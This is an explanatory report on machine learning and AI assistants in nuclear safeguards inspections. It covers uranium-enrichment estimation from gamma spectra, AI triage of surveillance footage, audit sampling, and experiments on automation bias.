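A more ambitious approach is to train a model to estimate enrichment directly from the spectrum, without the equation. This could help where the equation doesn't apply, such as when the object's shape or the material in front of it is unknown. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), a paper on verifying very small nuclear tests, reports that researchers have applied such models to spectra from low-resolution detectors, spectra with very low counts and spectra from heavily shielded material.

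An older study shows the difficulties in more detail. In *Machine Learning technique for isotopic determination of radioisotopes using HPGe γ-ray spectra* (2023), Khatiwada, Klasky and colleagues wanted a method for emergency teams who find an unknown radioactive object. They simulated about 46,000 germanium-detector spectra of uranium shells, spheres and cylinders, some behind iron, lead or other materials. They trained several kinds of model to estimate the fraction of uranium-235.

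Models trained and tested on spectra from the same kind of unshielded object had an average error of at most about 0.2 percentage points. For most models, the error rose to 10–15 percentage points when they were trained on unshielded spheres and tested on unshielded cylinders. It was about as large when they were trained on unshielded uranium and tested on shielded uranium. Most models trained on shielded objects and tested on unshielded ones had errors below one percentage point, because the training data covered a wide range of materials and thicknesses.

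The team also tested the models on real measurements, including 14 of uranium oxide and 54 of depleted uranium shells. A neural network did best and roughly matched FRAM, a conventional program from Los Alamos. Choosing a model by its score on simulated spectra would have led to the wrong choice, because the same type of network was among the worst on the combined simulated data. Its average error there was 15 points without background subtraction, while a random forest (an average of many decision trees) had an error of 0.4 points.

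On simulated uranium spectra, the best learned models were far more accurate than FRAM, the conventional program, which had an error of 11 points, but this large advantage did not hold on real data.

These errors may be acceptable in an emergency, where the question is whether an object contains weapons-grade uranium. They are much too large for safeguards. For the depleted shells, the network's error was below five percentage points in most measurements, but an error of even one point would make a 5.0% cylinder measure as 4.0%. For an ordinary cylinder with a known shape and a measurable wall, the equation is already adequate, and inspectors can see which input caused a strange result.

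### Conditions missing from the training data

A trained model returns a number for any spectrum, even one unlike anything in its training data. Several things in a real plant could produce such a spectrum.

Cylinders go back and forth between plants, and uranium from an earlier shipment can stick to the inner wall, where the detector is most sensitive. Decay products of uranium-238 can also build up there. Smith mentions commercial processes that concentrate them up to tenfold, which raises the background under the 186 keV peak. Uranium recovered from spent fuel contains traces of uranium-232, whose decay products add a strong peak near 240 keV. Cylinders stored nearby add their own 186 keV gamma rays, which make the enrichment look too high.

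Simulations can leave all of this out, and they can also model the detector inaccurately. Khatiwada and colleagues found that their simulated spectra disagreed with real ones at the lowest and highest energies. Restricting the models to 100–1,000 keV reduced the errors, but the team noted that this kind of fix doesn't carry over to other cases unless someone knows what caused the disagreement.

Inspectors can tell whether a detector has drifted by measuring a reference source at the start and end of the day. The HM-5 contains a small caesium source for this purpose, but that source only sets the energy scale. A uranium sample in a thin-walled container also tests the calibration, but it doesn't test the correction for the container wall, so inspectors should also measure the sample behind a steel plate of known thickness.

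Residuals are the differences between the measured spectrum and the expected one. A conventional fit produces them automatically. An unexplained bump in them near 240 keV, for example, would suggest reprocessed uranium. A model that outputs only an enrichment value produces no residuals, but its developers can create them by simulating the spectrum for the predicted enrichment and measured wall thickness and comparing it with the measured spectrum.

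Voxel selection makes this check less useful. In tests by Vavrek and colleagues, the average misfit fell from 2.81 to 1.71 after selection, partly because the software can drop voxels that fit badly. If a residue on the wall caused the misfit, searching for the best voxels on that spectrum could remove some of the evidence. The IAEA should fix the selection beforehand using reference samples and also analyse the spectrum from the full detector.

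Running GEM alongside a learned model on the same spectrum takes almost no extra work, and a disagreement larger than their combined uncertainty should go to the inspector. But if both use the same wrong wall thickness, they may agree on a wrong answer. A peak-ratio method avoids this problem because it compares peaks from uranium-235 and uranium-238 and works out the absorption from the spectrum itself, so nobody has to enter the wall thickness. Its drawbacks are that the uranium-238 peaks are weak and that the uranium must be several months old for its decay products to build up. The IAEA's target for this method is 4.8% for low-enriched uranium behind 10 mm of steel.

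Uranium-235's gamma rays alone can also give a rough check on the wall's thickness. Steel absorbs more of them at 144 keV than at 205 keV, so the ratio of the two peaks depends on the thickness. By Smith's figures, a 1 mm error in thickness corresponds to a change of just under 5% in the ratio. Both peaks are weak, so collecting enough counts took too long for enrichment measurements, and Smith knew of no published use of the technique for that purpose. A large modern detector might make it practical, and an assistant could run the check in the background.

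Results from a learned model should also include an uncertainty, and the IAEA should test whether that uncertainty is realistic. About two-thirds of results on known samples should fall within one stated standard deviation of the true value. In the voxel-selection tests, four of the six results fell within that range before the selection and three did afterward.

### When to repeat a measurement or take a sample

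Inspectors judge the difference between the measured and declared values against the uncertainty of the measurement, so the same difference can be unremarkable with one detector and alarming with another. If a cylinder declared at 5.0% is measured at 4.43%, the difference is 1.7 standard deviations with an HM-5, 3.2 with the cadmium zinc telluride detector and 4.2 with the electrically cooled germanium detector.

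The threshold for action has to allow for false alarms. Suppose inspectors measure 69 correctly declared cylinders, the number from the sampling plan. With a threshold of two standard deviations, about three of them would raise an alarm by chance. With a threshold of three, only about one inspection in five would produce a false alarm. It is therefore sensible to repeat a measurement at two standard deviations and to consider a laboratory sample at three.

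| Difference from the declaration | Next step |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 standard deviations | Record it and include it in the average for the stratum |
| 2–3 standard deviations | Check the cylinder type, wall and calibration; measure again at another spot |
| More than 3 standard deviations | Do the same with a more accurate detector; take a sample if the difference remains |
| Small, but in the same direction for most cylinders | Check the calibration and wall data; sample a few cylinders if the shift remains |

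The last row covers errors too small to detect in a single measurement. If an assistant uses a wall thickness 1 mm too small for all 69 cylinders, the typical HM-5 result is only 1.7 standard deviations low. But averaging 69 results reduces the random uncertainty from 6% to 0.7%. Combined with the 3% systematic uncertainty, the total is 3.1%, so the average is 3.7 standard deviations low. An assistant could keep this running average during the inspection and alert the inspectors while they can still remeasure the walls.

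Repeating a measurement with the same detector reduces only the random error. Four HM-5 measurements of one cylinder lower the total uncertainty from 6.7% to 4.2%, but no number of repeats can bring it below the systematic 3%. A single measurement with an electrically cooled germanium detector has a lower uncertainty of 2.7%. The inspector should move the detector between measurements, because a second reading through the same patch of rust or residue may repeat the same error.

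Laboratory analysis of a sample leaves little uncertainty about enrichment. The IAEA's target for mass spectrometry on low-enriched uranium hexafluoride is a relative uncertainty of 0.07%, so a measured enrichment of 5.0% would be accurate to within about 0.004 percentage points. Five to ten grams is enough, but the sample represents the cylinder only if the cylinder's contents are well mixed.

Inspectors can sometimes use COMPUCEA, a transportable system, to measure a sample's uranium content and enrichment on site instead of sending it to a laboratory abroad. The method requires dissolving about 5 g of material. For low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the IAEA's provisional target for the uncertainty of the enrichment result is 0.25%, less than a tenth of that of the best measurement through the cylinder wall. The gamma-ray counting alone takes 100 minutes per sample, so inspectors can use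 COMPUCEA for a few doubtful cylinders but not for all 69.

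## Reviewing surveillance footage

An enrichment measurement shows what a cylinder held on the day inspectors measured it. To rely on that result a year later, they need continuity of knowledge. They preserve it with seals on single containers and cameras in rooms.

Suppose inspectors verify the spent fuel in a reactor's storage pool in March and return in September. Fuel can leave the pool only in a heavy shielded cask, which a crane lifts through one hatch. If six months of pictures show no cask at the hatch, the fuel is still there. But if the camera recorded nothing for a week in June, a cask could have left then, and the inspectors may have to verify the pool again. Verifying again is barely practical for some material, such as spent fuel that the operator has closed inside a dry storage cask, where inspectors can't easily get an instrument to the individual assemblies.

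The IAEA also uses cameras in place of inspectors during long operations. Refuelling a light water reactor, the most common kind, can take weeks, so cameras and radiation detectors record it, and inspectors check afterwards whether the operator did what it declared.

Most surveillance footage shows nothing happening. An inspector who reports that no cask left the pool relies on every uneventful hour of it, so software that chooses which hours a person can skip takes over part of the verification.

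### Manual review and motion triggers

Inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear safeguards authority, review footage in a video review room in Luxembourg, according to the Joint Research Centre's *The JRC explains* (2026). They compare the pictures with what the operator has declared. For more than two decades, safeguards inspectors used the GARS program for this. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, by Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), describes its replacement, which plays footage from several cameras in sync, so an inspector can follow a cask from the pool to the door without matching the times by hand.

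The simplest way to skip footage in which nothing happens is a motion trigger. The inspector draws an area of interest, perhaps around the hatch, and the software compares each picture of that area with the one before. Suppose the area contains 10,000 pixels and the trigger is a change in 5% of them, or 500. A cask that changes 3,000 pixels would set it off, but so would a worker who changes 600 or a lamp that changes all of them.

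*Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* (2015) explains that motion triggers can work well for regular processes, but that whoever draws the trigger areas has to know the plant. VideoZoom, an early alternative from the Joint Research Centre, looked for changes across the whole picture and summarised them in four layers of increasing detail, so that a reviewer could zoom in on anything that looked relevant. IAEA inspectors tried it on a set of test reviews, with promising results. It removed the risk of drawing an area in the wrong place, but a person still had to judge which changes mattered.

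### Detecting casks instead of motion

The IAEA then trained a neural network to recognise spent fuel casks. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network reached a mean average precision of 92.9% in a test on 475 pictures. This score averages precision, the share of the network's detections that really are casks, over the whole range of recall, the share of real casks that it finds. Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, so 92.9% is not the share of casks found, and it gives no miss rate for the threshold an inspector would use.

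*Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* describes a network trained on about 1,900 pictures and tested on pictures chosen at random. Random selection can put one frame of a cask transfer in the training set and the next, almost identical frame in the test set. The test score therefore probably overstates how well the network would perform on footage from a camera not used in training.

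A single picture of a cask above the water also can't show whether the cask is going in or coming out. To detect the direction of movement, the IAEA and its partners trained a second kind of network on video clips, with some early success.

By 2024 the IAEA had a system to detect casks moving from the pool to dry storage at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design that operators refuel while it is running. Inspectors find reviewing footage of these movements especially burdensome. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, found the system far more accurate than motion detection in tests. IAEA servers analyse the pictures as they arrive from the plant, and the review software can then fill in a report template with the activities the model has found. This saves typing, but if the model misses a cask, nothing in the template shows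 the inspector that an entry is missing.

### Models that inspectors train themselves

A detector for one type of cask is of little use at a plant where inspectors need to detect drums or fuel assemblies. The Joint Research Centre therefore developed the Next Generation Model Trainer, which inspectors use to train a separate model for each camera and area of interest. The developers and colleagues from Euratom and the IAEA describe it in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026), published in the *ESARDA Bulletin*, a safeguards research journal.

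The main obstacle is labelling the footage to train a model. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* that the footage is too sensitive to send to an outside company, and inspectors don't have time to label thousands of pictures for every camera. One option is to train the model on artificial pictures and a small number of real ones. Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira (2022) tried this in a laboratory and report encouraging results in *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*.

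The new tool instead reduces the number of values that must be learned from labelled frames. A large vision model, already trained on other pictures, turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a small classifier learns to sort those lists into "relevant" and "not relevant". If each list has 768 numbers, a simple classifier needs only 769 adjustable values, while the vision model may have many millions. The classifier can therefore learn from far fewer labelled frames.

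The tool also uses active learning, in which software selects the frames expected to improve the model most and a person labels them. In *A model-agnostic active learning approach for animal detection from camera traps*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) select wildlife pictures based on how uncertain the detector is and how much the pictures differ from one another. At a fuel pool, an inspector could be given a picture of a half-hidden cask to label instead of another picture of still water. Label propagation then copies the inspector's labels to similar frames.

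The classifier can be confidently wrong, for example by giving a frame that shows an unfamiliar cask a relevance score of 0.02. Software that selects only frames with scores near 0.5 for labelling will never show that frame to the inspector. Label propagation can also spread a single mistaken "not relevant" label to dozens of frames. Adding some randomly chosen frames to the labelling queue would give inspectors a chance to find such errors.

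The IAEA would need at least 1,400 models to train a separate one for each of its cameras. It would also have to test each model, because a low miss rate at one hatch is weak evidence of a low miss rate at another.

### Searching footage with a sentence

In *FatCat*, published in the same volume of the *ESARDA Bulletin*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) present a different approach. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's tool of the same name uses general image-and-text models, which developers typically train on huge numbers of captioned pictures. These models turn pictures and sentences into lists of numbers that software can compare, much as a records search compares a question with a passage. An inspector could type "crane lifting a white cask" and get the best-matching frames, then type a new sentence to look for something else, without labelling images or retraining the model.

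The laboratory tried the toolkit during a training exercise, on footage meant to resemble real safeguards footage. The software processed the footage overnight, and the team showed the participants the detected objects on the last day. The participants liked the text prompts. Their reaction is a good sign that inspectors would use such a tool, but it doesn't measure how many relevant frames a search would miss.

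The two teams take different approaches. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues cite the lack of pretrained models for safeguards objects as a reason to train on each camera. A general model's training data probably includes plenty of cranes and drums but few spent fuel casks, and its results may change if the inspector types "flask" instead of "cask". But it can search for things nobody thought to label, such as a tarpaulin over the hatch. The same laboratory's *The VIBES Are Shifting* (2024), a study of tools for researchers who examine online images, describes traditional vision models as lacking this flexibility.

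The trained model looks like the better choice for a camera that films the same hatch for years. FatCat may be more useful for answering an unusual question about old footage, or for checking what the trained model left out.

### The test behind the 98% figure

In May 2026 the Joint Research Centre reported that its tool cuts the number of events needing manual review by 98% "while still spotting everything that matters". In its example, the tool reduced 700 events from a six-month period to 11. The Centre doesn't name the facility, say how many of the 700 events were relevant or define a miss. Inspectors took part in a lengthy validation, and Casado-Coscolla and colleagues present results from a campaign at the inspectorates. However, the Centre doesn't say whether the 98% figure comes from that campaign.

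The size of the reduction also depends on the starting number. The 700 events were probably motion alerts, since the Centre mentions false alarms. If so, a camera facing a busy corridor would show a larger reduction than one facing a quiet vault, even with equally good models. If only three or four of the 700 events were relevant, that would be far too few to establish a low miss rate, even if the model found them all.

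There are several reasonable ways to count a model's misses. Suppose a plant makes ten cask transfers of three hours each, and the camera takes a picture every ten minutes, so each transfer appears in 18 frames. The model flags one frame in each of nine transfers and nothing in the tenth. It has found 90% of the transfers but only 5% of the frames that show them. One frame may be enough to get an inspector's attention, but not to show where the cask went.

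Euratom inspectors were already using the tool in their reviews in May and were extending it to installations across the EU. The Centre does not say how many cameras or sites it covers, but the tool is much closer to routine use than Inspecta, Sandia's voice assistant, was in its last published tests.

### What is in the other 9,800 events

Apply the same reduction to 10,000 events and 200 remain. If each takes two minutes to review, the work falls from 333 hours to less than seven. Now suppose that 20 of the 10,000 events show a cask leaving the pool, and compare three programs:

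| Program | Events left to review | Casks among them | Casks among the other 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every cask | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Misses a quarter of the casks | 200 | 15 | 5 |
| Picks events at random | 200 | Usually none or one | Usually 19 or 20 |

All three cut the workload by 98%, which measures time saved. The safety of the method depends on the results in the last column.

IAEA head Rafael Grossi gave the analysis of surveillance footage as an example of what AI already does in safeguards, and added that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right" (*IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*, Nuclear Engineering International). But a person who sees only the 200 selected events can correct false alarms but can't find events the software missed, so someone also has to look at the events it left out.

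Inspectors can check the software against the operator's declarations, which they already have. If the operator declares a cask transfer on 4 May and the software flags nothing that day, either the declaration or the software is wrong. Inspectors can use these comparisons to calculate a miss rate for declared transfers. That rate may not apply to diversions, because an operator diverting fuel wouldn't declare the transfer and might use a different cask or door.

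The other check is a random audit, in which an inspector reviews a sample of the 9,800. The calculation is the same as for a sampling plan, with missed events in place of falsified cylinders. The table gives the chance that an audit finds at least one missed event, assuming the inspector recognises any that are in the sample.

| Missed events among the 9,800 | Audit of 300 | Audit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
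| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 27% | 66% |
| 50 | 79% | More than 99% |

Auditing 300 of the 9,800 takes ten hours at two minutes each, which still leaves a saving of 95% compared with full review. An audit of this size can show that a model has stopped working, but it is unlikely to find a single diversion. Even if it finds no missed events, there could still be up to about 95 of them, at the usual 95% confidence level. To have a 90% chance of finding one particular missed event, inspectors would have to review 8,820 of the 9,800, and the software would then save them little time.

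Inspectors can make better use of the same ten hours by concentrating on rejected events that scored close to the threshold. Suppose 800 of the 9,800 rejected events scored just below it, and eight of the ten missed events are among them. Reviewing 250 of those 800 and 50 of the rest gives a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with 27% if the 300 reviews are spread evenly. But if the model confidently rejected all ten, the chance drops to about 5%. The IAEA and Euratom therefore need a reasonably large random sample as well. They could also run a FatCat-style search for casks over the rejected events, because a model built differently may make different mistakes.

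Reviewers may not look closely at a clip if they know the software has already rejected it. It would help to mix the rejected clips chosen for audit with the flagged ones, without marking which are which.

### When the camera or the routine changes

A model trained for one camera is fitted to that camera's view. Suppose a technician replaces the camera at the hatch and the new one points a few degrees to the left. The area of interest is a fixed rectangle in the picture, so it now covers a wall. Every frame gets a low score, and the number of flagged events falls from 11 in six months to zero, which looks on the screen like an unusually quiet period.

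IAEA review software could already detect black images and missing scenes when *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* proposed improvements to it. A shifted camera view is harder to detect because every picture is present and well lit. Software could check daily whether fixed landmarks, such as the pool's edge and the door frame, match a reference picture. It could also alert inspectors when a camera flags far fewer events than usual.

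Plant routines change as well. The operator may buy casks of a different shape, send them out through another door or put up scaffolding for a repair. Some changes cause many false alarms, which inspectors will notice at their next review, but if the model classifies a new cask as background, it raises no alarm and inspectors may not notice the error.

After such a change, inspectors should go back to full review or redrawn motion triggers until they have labelled new frames and tested the retrained model. The test footage should come from later weeks than the training footage, so that it doesn't contain near-copies of the training frames. Inspectors can also run the new model over old footage if they have kept it, whereas they can't go back and make a measurement they skipped.

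### Lessons for speech and text assistants

The Joint Research Centre's tool has a simpler task than a voice or records assistant. It answers one yes-or-no question about one view, and the inspector can check a flagged event by looking at the picture. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* notes in its summary of a 2025 meeting that language models can do many kinds of task. That breadth makes them much harder to test, because no fixed set of cases covers what inspectors might ask. A 98% cut in video events does not show that an assistant can recognize "five" spoken through a respirator or read the right row of an inventory list.

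Local training may transfer better from video to speech models. Inspectors could adapt a speech model with recordings of item numbers read aloud beside a plant's own pumps, much as they train a video model on footage of that plant's hatch.

Audits of rejected material would suit a records assistant too, since its search also leaves most of the file unread. An inspector could check a random sample of the documents that the search didn't return to see whether any of them answers the question. A voice assistant like Inspecta is harder to audit this way because it overwrites the sound from before the wake phrase within about two seconds. If it fails to recognise the phrase and the inspector doesn't notice, there is no recording of the spoken note for an auditor to check.

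## Checking the assistant's output

When an assistant misreads a seal or misquotes an old report, the inspector using it is often the only person who can catch the mistake before it enters the record. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the inspector less likely to catch it. An inspector can follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). In experiments, people reject a machine's false alarms fairly well but are much worse at finding problems it missed.

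### Sandia's experiments

The published experiments closest to inspection work come from Sandia, which tested online participants and its own employees in place of IAEA inspectors.

*Trust Factors in Voice User Interfaces for International Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors* (Coram, Divis and colleagues, 2024) tested a simulated voice assistant called VAL on 237 people in one experiment and 158 in another. Each participant looked at 75 seals and decided whether to keep or replace each one. VAL read out each seal's number and a verdict on tampering, which was right 80% of the time. It reported tampering on ten intact seals, missed it on five damaged ones and gave the wrong number for eight others.

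Participants followed VAL's verdict in about a third of the trials where it was wrong, and they often failed to notice when a seal number was wrong. Participants who also heard how confident VAL was when it reported tampering followed fewer wrong verdicts but missed more wrong numbers, perhaps because they were concentrating on the scratches.

A third of the seals in the study showed tampering, and participants lost a three-cent bonus for a wrong answer. Inspectors have much more at stake, but they see far fewer tampered seals, and people tend to overlook rare things.

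*Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2024) tested a task in which participants could not check the assistant's output by looking, as they could with a seal. The voice interface, VAL, read out a container's measurement, and participants compared it with a written declaration. In the preliminary results, neither the chance to remeasure nor information about the container's history made much difference to how much people trusted VAL. The team was still analysing accuracy.

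A separate Sandia project examined errors from image-analysis tools. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues' *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024) reports the project's main experiments in full. Only the abstract of Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues' *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* is public. Participants searched cloudy images for a T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes. A simulated tool drew a box around its suggested target. The table compares 37 people who worked without the tool with three of the groups that used it.

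| Tool's accuracy | People's overall accuracy | False alarms they rejected | Targets they found when the tool missed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80% | – | 74% of all targets |
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

The most accurate tool in the table gave the best overall results, but its users found only about 52% of the targets it missed, while people with no tool found 74% of targets. The 52% is a rough figure because each participant in that group saw only four such misses. The real gap may be wider, because the groups with the tool consisted of online workers with better track records. In later experiments with less selected workers, users found 19% to 51% of the missed targets.

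Telling participants to look out for missed targets made no significant difference. But participants told that the images without a target mattered most found 36–51% of the missed targets, while those told that all images mattered equally found 20–30%. An instruction such as "confirm that every unflagged seal is intact" may therefore help more than a general warning that the software makes mistakes.

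Expertise also seems to protect users from an assistant's errors. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues asked novices online and a small group of Sandia's nuclear fuel cycle experts to find cooling towers in photographs. The computer vision tool that assisted them was 80% accurate. Its errors made the novices less accurate than they were without help but did not harm the experts' performance. Inspectors are also experts, but the team expects them to behave more like novices when they face unfamiliar equipment.

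The layout of information can cause similar mistakes without any AI. In Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues' *Cognitive Science Evaluation of Safeguards Inspector List Comparison Activities*, 15 Sandia employees compared lists of 36 seal and container numbers. When both lists were in the same order, they worked fastest but missed more seal numbers with two digits swapped. When the orders differed, colour coding that showed which column to search saved time without a significant loss of accuracy. An assistant that sorts the inspector's list to match the plant's should therefore compare the digits itself.

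Sandia National Laboratories' *How to multitask when nuclear nonproliferation is on the line* reports that, in related tests, people who took photographs were better at spotting changes since an earlier visit. They were also more confident, including when they were wrong.

### Recent experiments with doctors

The best recent experiments with real AI systems come from medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant that answers from retrieved documents and cites them, as a safeguards records assistant would. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then could revise their answers after seeing the assistant's answers and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistant helped them correct 110 wrong answers, but they changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

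Citations made the assistant's errors more persuasive. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did. An inspector could similarly be misled by a link to a genuine but superseded accounting report.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. They had a time limit for half the images. In about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct judgment after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less. Because the experts were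 estimating a number, this experiment is probably the closest to judging a doubtful enrichment measurement.

People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI and could consult GPT-4o on six fictitious cases. Physicians given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free advice. The difference was 14 percentage points, according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

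These physicians and pathologists were doing their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did realistic tasks from their own field. Inspectors may therefore do better than Sandia's online participants. But unlike the pathologists, inspectors may have to work in respirators or in a second language after a long flight, and someone may have arranged the evidence to deceive them.

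### One real flag in 200

Inspectors also have to deal with far more false alarms than the participants in these experiments. Suppose 1 item in 10,000 is anomalous, and a tool catches 99% of anomalies and wrongly flags 2% of normal items. For a million items, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 99 | 1 |
| Normal | 19,998 | 979,902 |

Only 99 of the 20,097 flags are real, or about 1 in 200. If p is the share of anomalous items, s the share of them that the tool catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

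share of flags that are real = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Raising s to 100% barely changes the result. For half the flags to be real, f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01%.

A reviewer who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 99.5% of the time. If fatigue leads reviewers to dismiss one in ten of the flags that mark real anomalies, they miss about ten anomalies, while the tool misses one.

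The IAEA could raise the threshold for a flag. Suppose the tool then catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 0.2% of normal items. The number of flags falls to about 2,090, of which 1 in 23 is real. If the lighter workload lets reviewers recognise 99% of the real ones, they find 89 of the 100 anomalies, as many as the tired reviewers found, with about a tenth of the work.

However, most of the anomalies overlooked with the low threshold are among the 20,097 flagged items, where a second reviewer could still find them. With the high threshold, ten of the overlooked anomalies are among the nearly 998,000 items that the tool never flagged. Misses among unflagged items are more dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to look at those items again.

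Gastelum and colleagues recommend accepting more false alarms to reduce misses, since people find false alarms easier to recognise, but they add that too many will make users ignore the tool. Sandia's search experiments can't show how many is too many for safeguards, because 60% or more of the images contained a target. The abstract on analytical tools reports that the IAEA's Department of Safeguards has "zero tolerance for false negatives" for some machine-learning uses, a standard that, taken literally, a tool could be sure to meet only by flagging everything.

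A second tool could reduce the number of false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, running it on the 20,097 flags would leave about 98 real ones and 400 false ones, or one real flag in five. It would also miss one anomaly that the first tool had flagged. Tools trained on similar pictures probably share some mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

### What the remedies cost

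One remedy is for inspectors to record their own reading before they see the assistant's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. This does not always work, since the physicians in Chanda's study all answered first and still gave up correct answers. But the record lets a colleague see what the inspector changed.

Inspectors can check the assistant by recording their own answer before they see its answer. For a seal number, this might take ten seconds, or about 67 hours a year for 24,000 seals. For camera footage, the inspector would have to watch everything, so the assistant would save no time. The method can't work for enrichment, because an inspector has no reading without the instrument. The inspector's answer should also stay hidden from the assistant until both are on record. *Clinician input steers AI toward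 accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a user's opinion can influence the model's answer. The inspector may then mistake a repetition of their own opinion for confirmation.

Having a second person check independently can catch more defects but also raise more false alarms. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports a study in which 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examined 140 parts. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and wrongly rejected 35% of the good ones. If two such inspectors worked independently and either could reject a part, they would miss only about 2% of defects but reject 58% of good parts. If both had to agree to reject a part, they would reject 12% of good parts but miss 28% of defects.

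An independent check by a second person doubles the labour, so the IAEA can hardly do one for every item. The check is less useful if both people see the same assistant's answer first. The first person may also take less care when someone else will check the work, a risk that Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) illustrates with anecdotes. It seems best to reserve independent checks for items that would change what the inspectors do next, such as a suspicious seal.

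Managers could insert known errors into the assistant's output to see whether inspectors catch them. Matzen and colleagues' results suggest that this may also keep people alert. With a tool that was 90% accurate, participants rejected 50% of its false alarms when these made up a third of its errors, and 89% when they made up two-thirds. The share of the tool's missed targets that participants found also rose, from 26% to 44%, but that increase wasn't statistically significant.

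Planted errors take time to review, and measuring an inspector's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 of them. One that is forgotten could end up in an official record or start a dispute with the operator, so planted errors are safer in training and in video review at headquarters than during a live inspection. In the example with one real flag in 200, adding ten staged cask movements to every 200 flags would give reviewers more to find.

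Displaying the assistant's confidence adds almost no work per item, but Coram and colleagues found that it can draw attention away from other checks. The confidence figure also has to be accurate, meaning the assistant should be right in about 70% of the cases it marks as 70%. Showing more decimal places made no significant difference in the seal experiment.

The assistant could instead suggest a second measurement when its confidence is low. According to the abstract of *Second Chances*, another experiment with simulated seal checks, these suggestions increased people's trust and made them more accurate on seals the assistant had correctly passed. The abstract gives no figures.

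Rejecting a reading on the screen should take no more taps than accepting it, and correcting a spoken entry after read-back should take no more effort than confirming it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort.

**Unaided practice.** Inspectors who always use an assistant may lose the skill they need to catch its errors, and new inspectors may never acquire it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned very little. Regular work without the assistant takes time, but random audits of video events can also serve as practice if inspectors don't see the software's result.

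### Comparing inspectors with and without the tool

A human reviewer won't necessarily catch an AI assistant's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, reviews three randomised trials in which doctors with a language model did not reliably outperform the model alone. Similarly, in Chanda and colleagues' study, the assistant alone was right 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions that three physicians rated. Physicians using it were right 82.6% of the time across the whole study.

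The best reply is that inspectors also make mistakes without AI. In See's study, experienced inspectors working without it missed 15% of defective parts. A tool that cut that to 10% would be an improvement, even if it caused some of those misses.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows how much it matters to compare people's decisions with and without AI when measuring automation bias. Pathologists diagnosed cases both ways in a randomised trial. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was also wrong. The AI turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in only the other 12, so counting all 93 as automation bias would greatly overstate it.

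For safeguards, a tool must do more than raise the average detection rate. Suppose people accept every correct flag and find 52% of the targets the tool misses, compared with 74% of all targets when they work alone, as in Sandia's search task. The tool then raises the average if it catches more than about 46% of targets, which almost any useful tool would do for ordinary defects. But if an operator can hide a defect from the tool every time, the inspector's chance of finding it falls from 74% to 52%.

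The IAEA could test whether the assistant helps inspectors find more defects by running mock inspections in which the same inspectors work with it on some days and without it on others, in random order. Some of the defects should be ones the assistant is known to miss. Detecting an increase from 85% to 90% in the share of defects found would take about 680 defects in each condition, or 34 per inspector for a group of 20. The IAEA should also record false alarms and the time taken, because an assistant that doesn't help inspectors find more defects may still be useful if it gives them time to measure more cylinders.

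## Testing the assistant and protecting it from tampering

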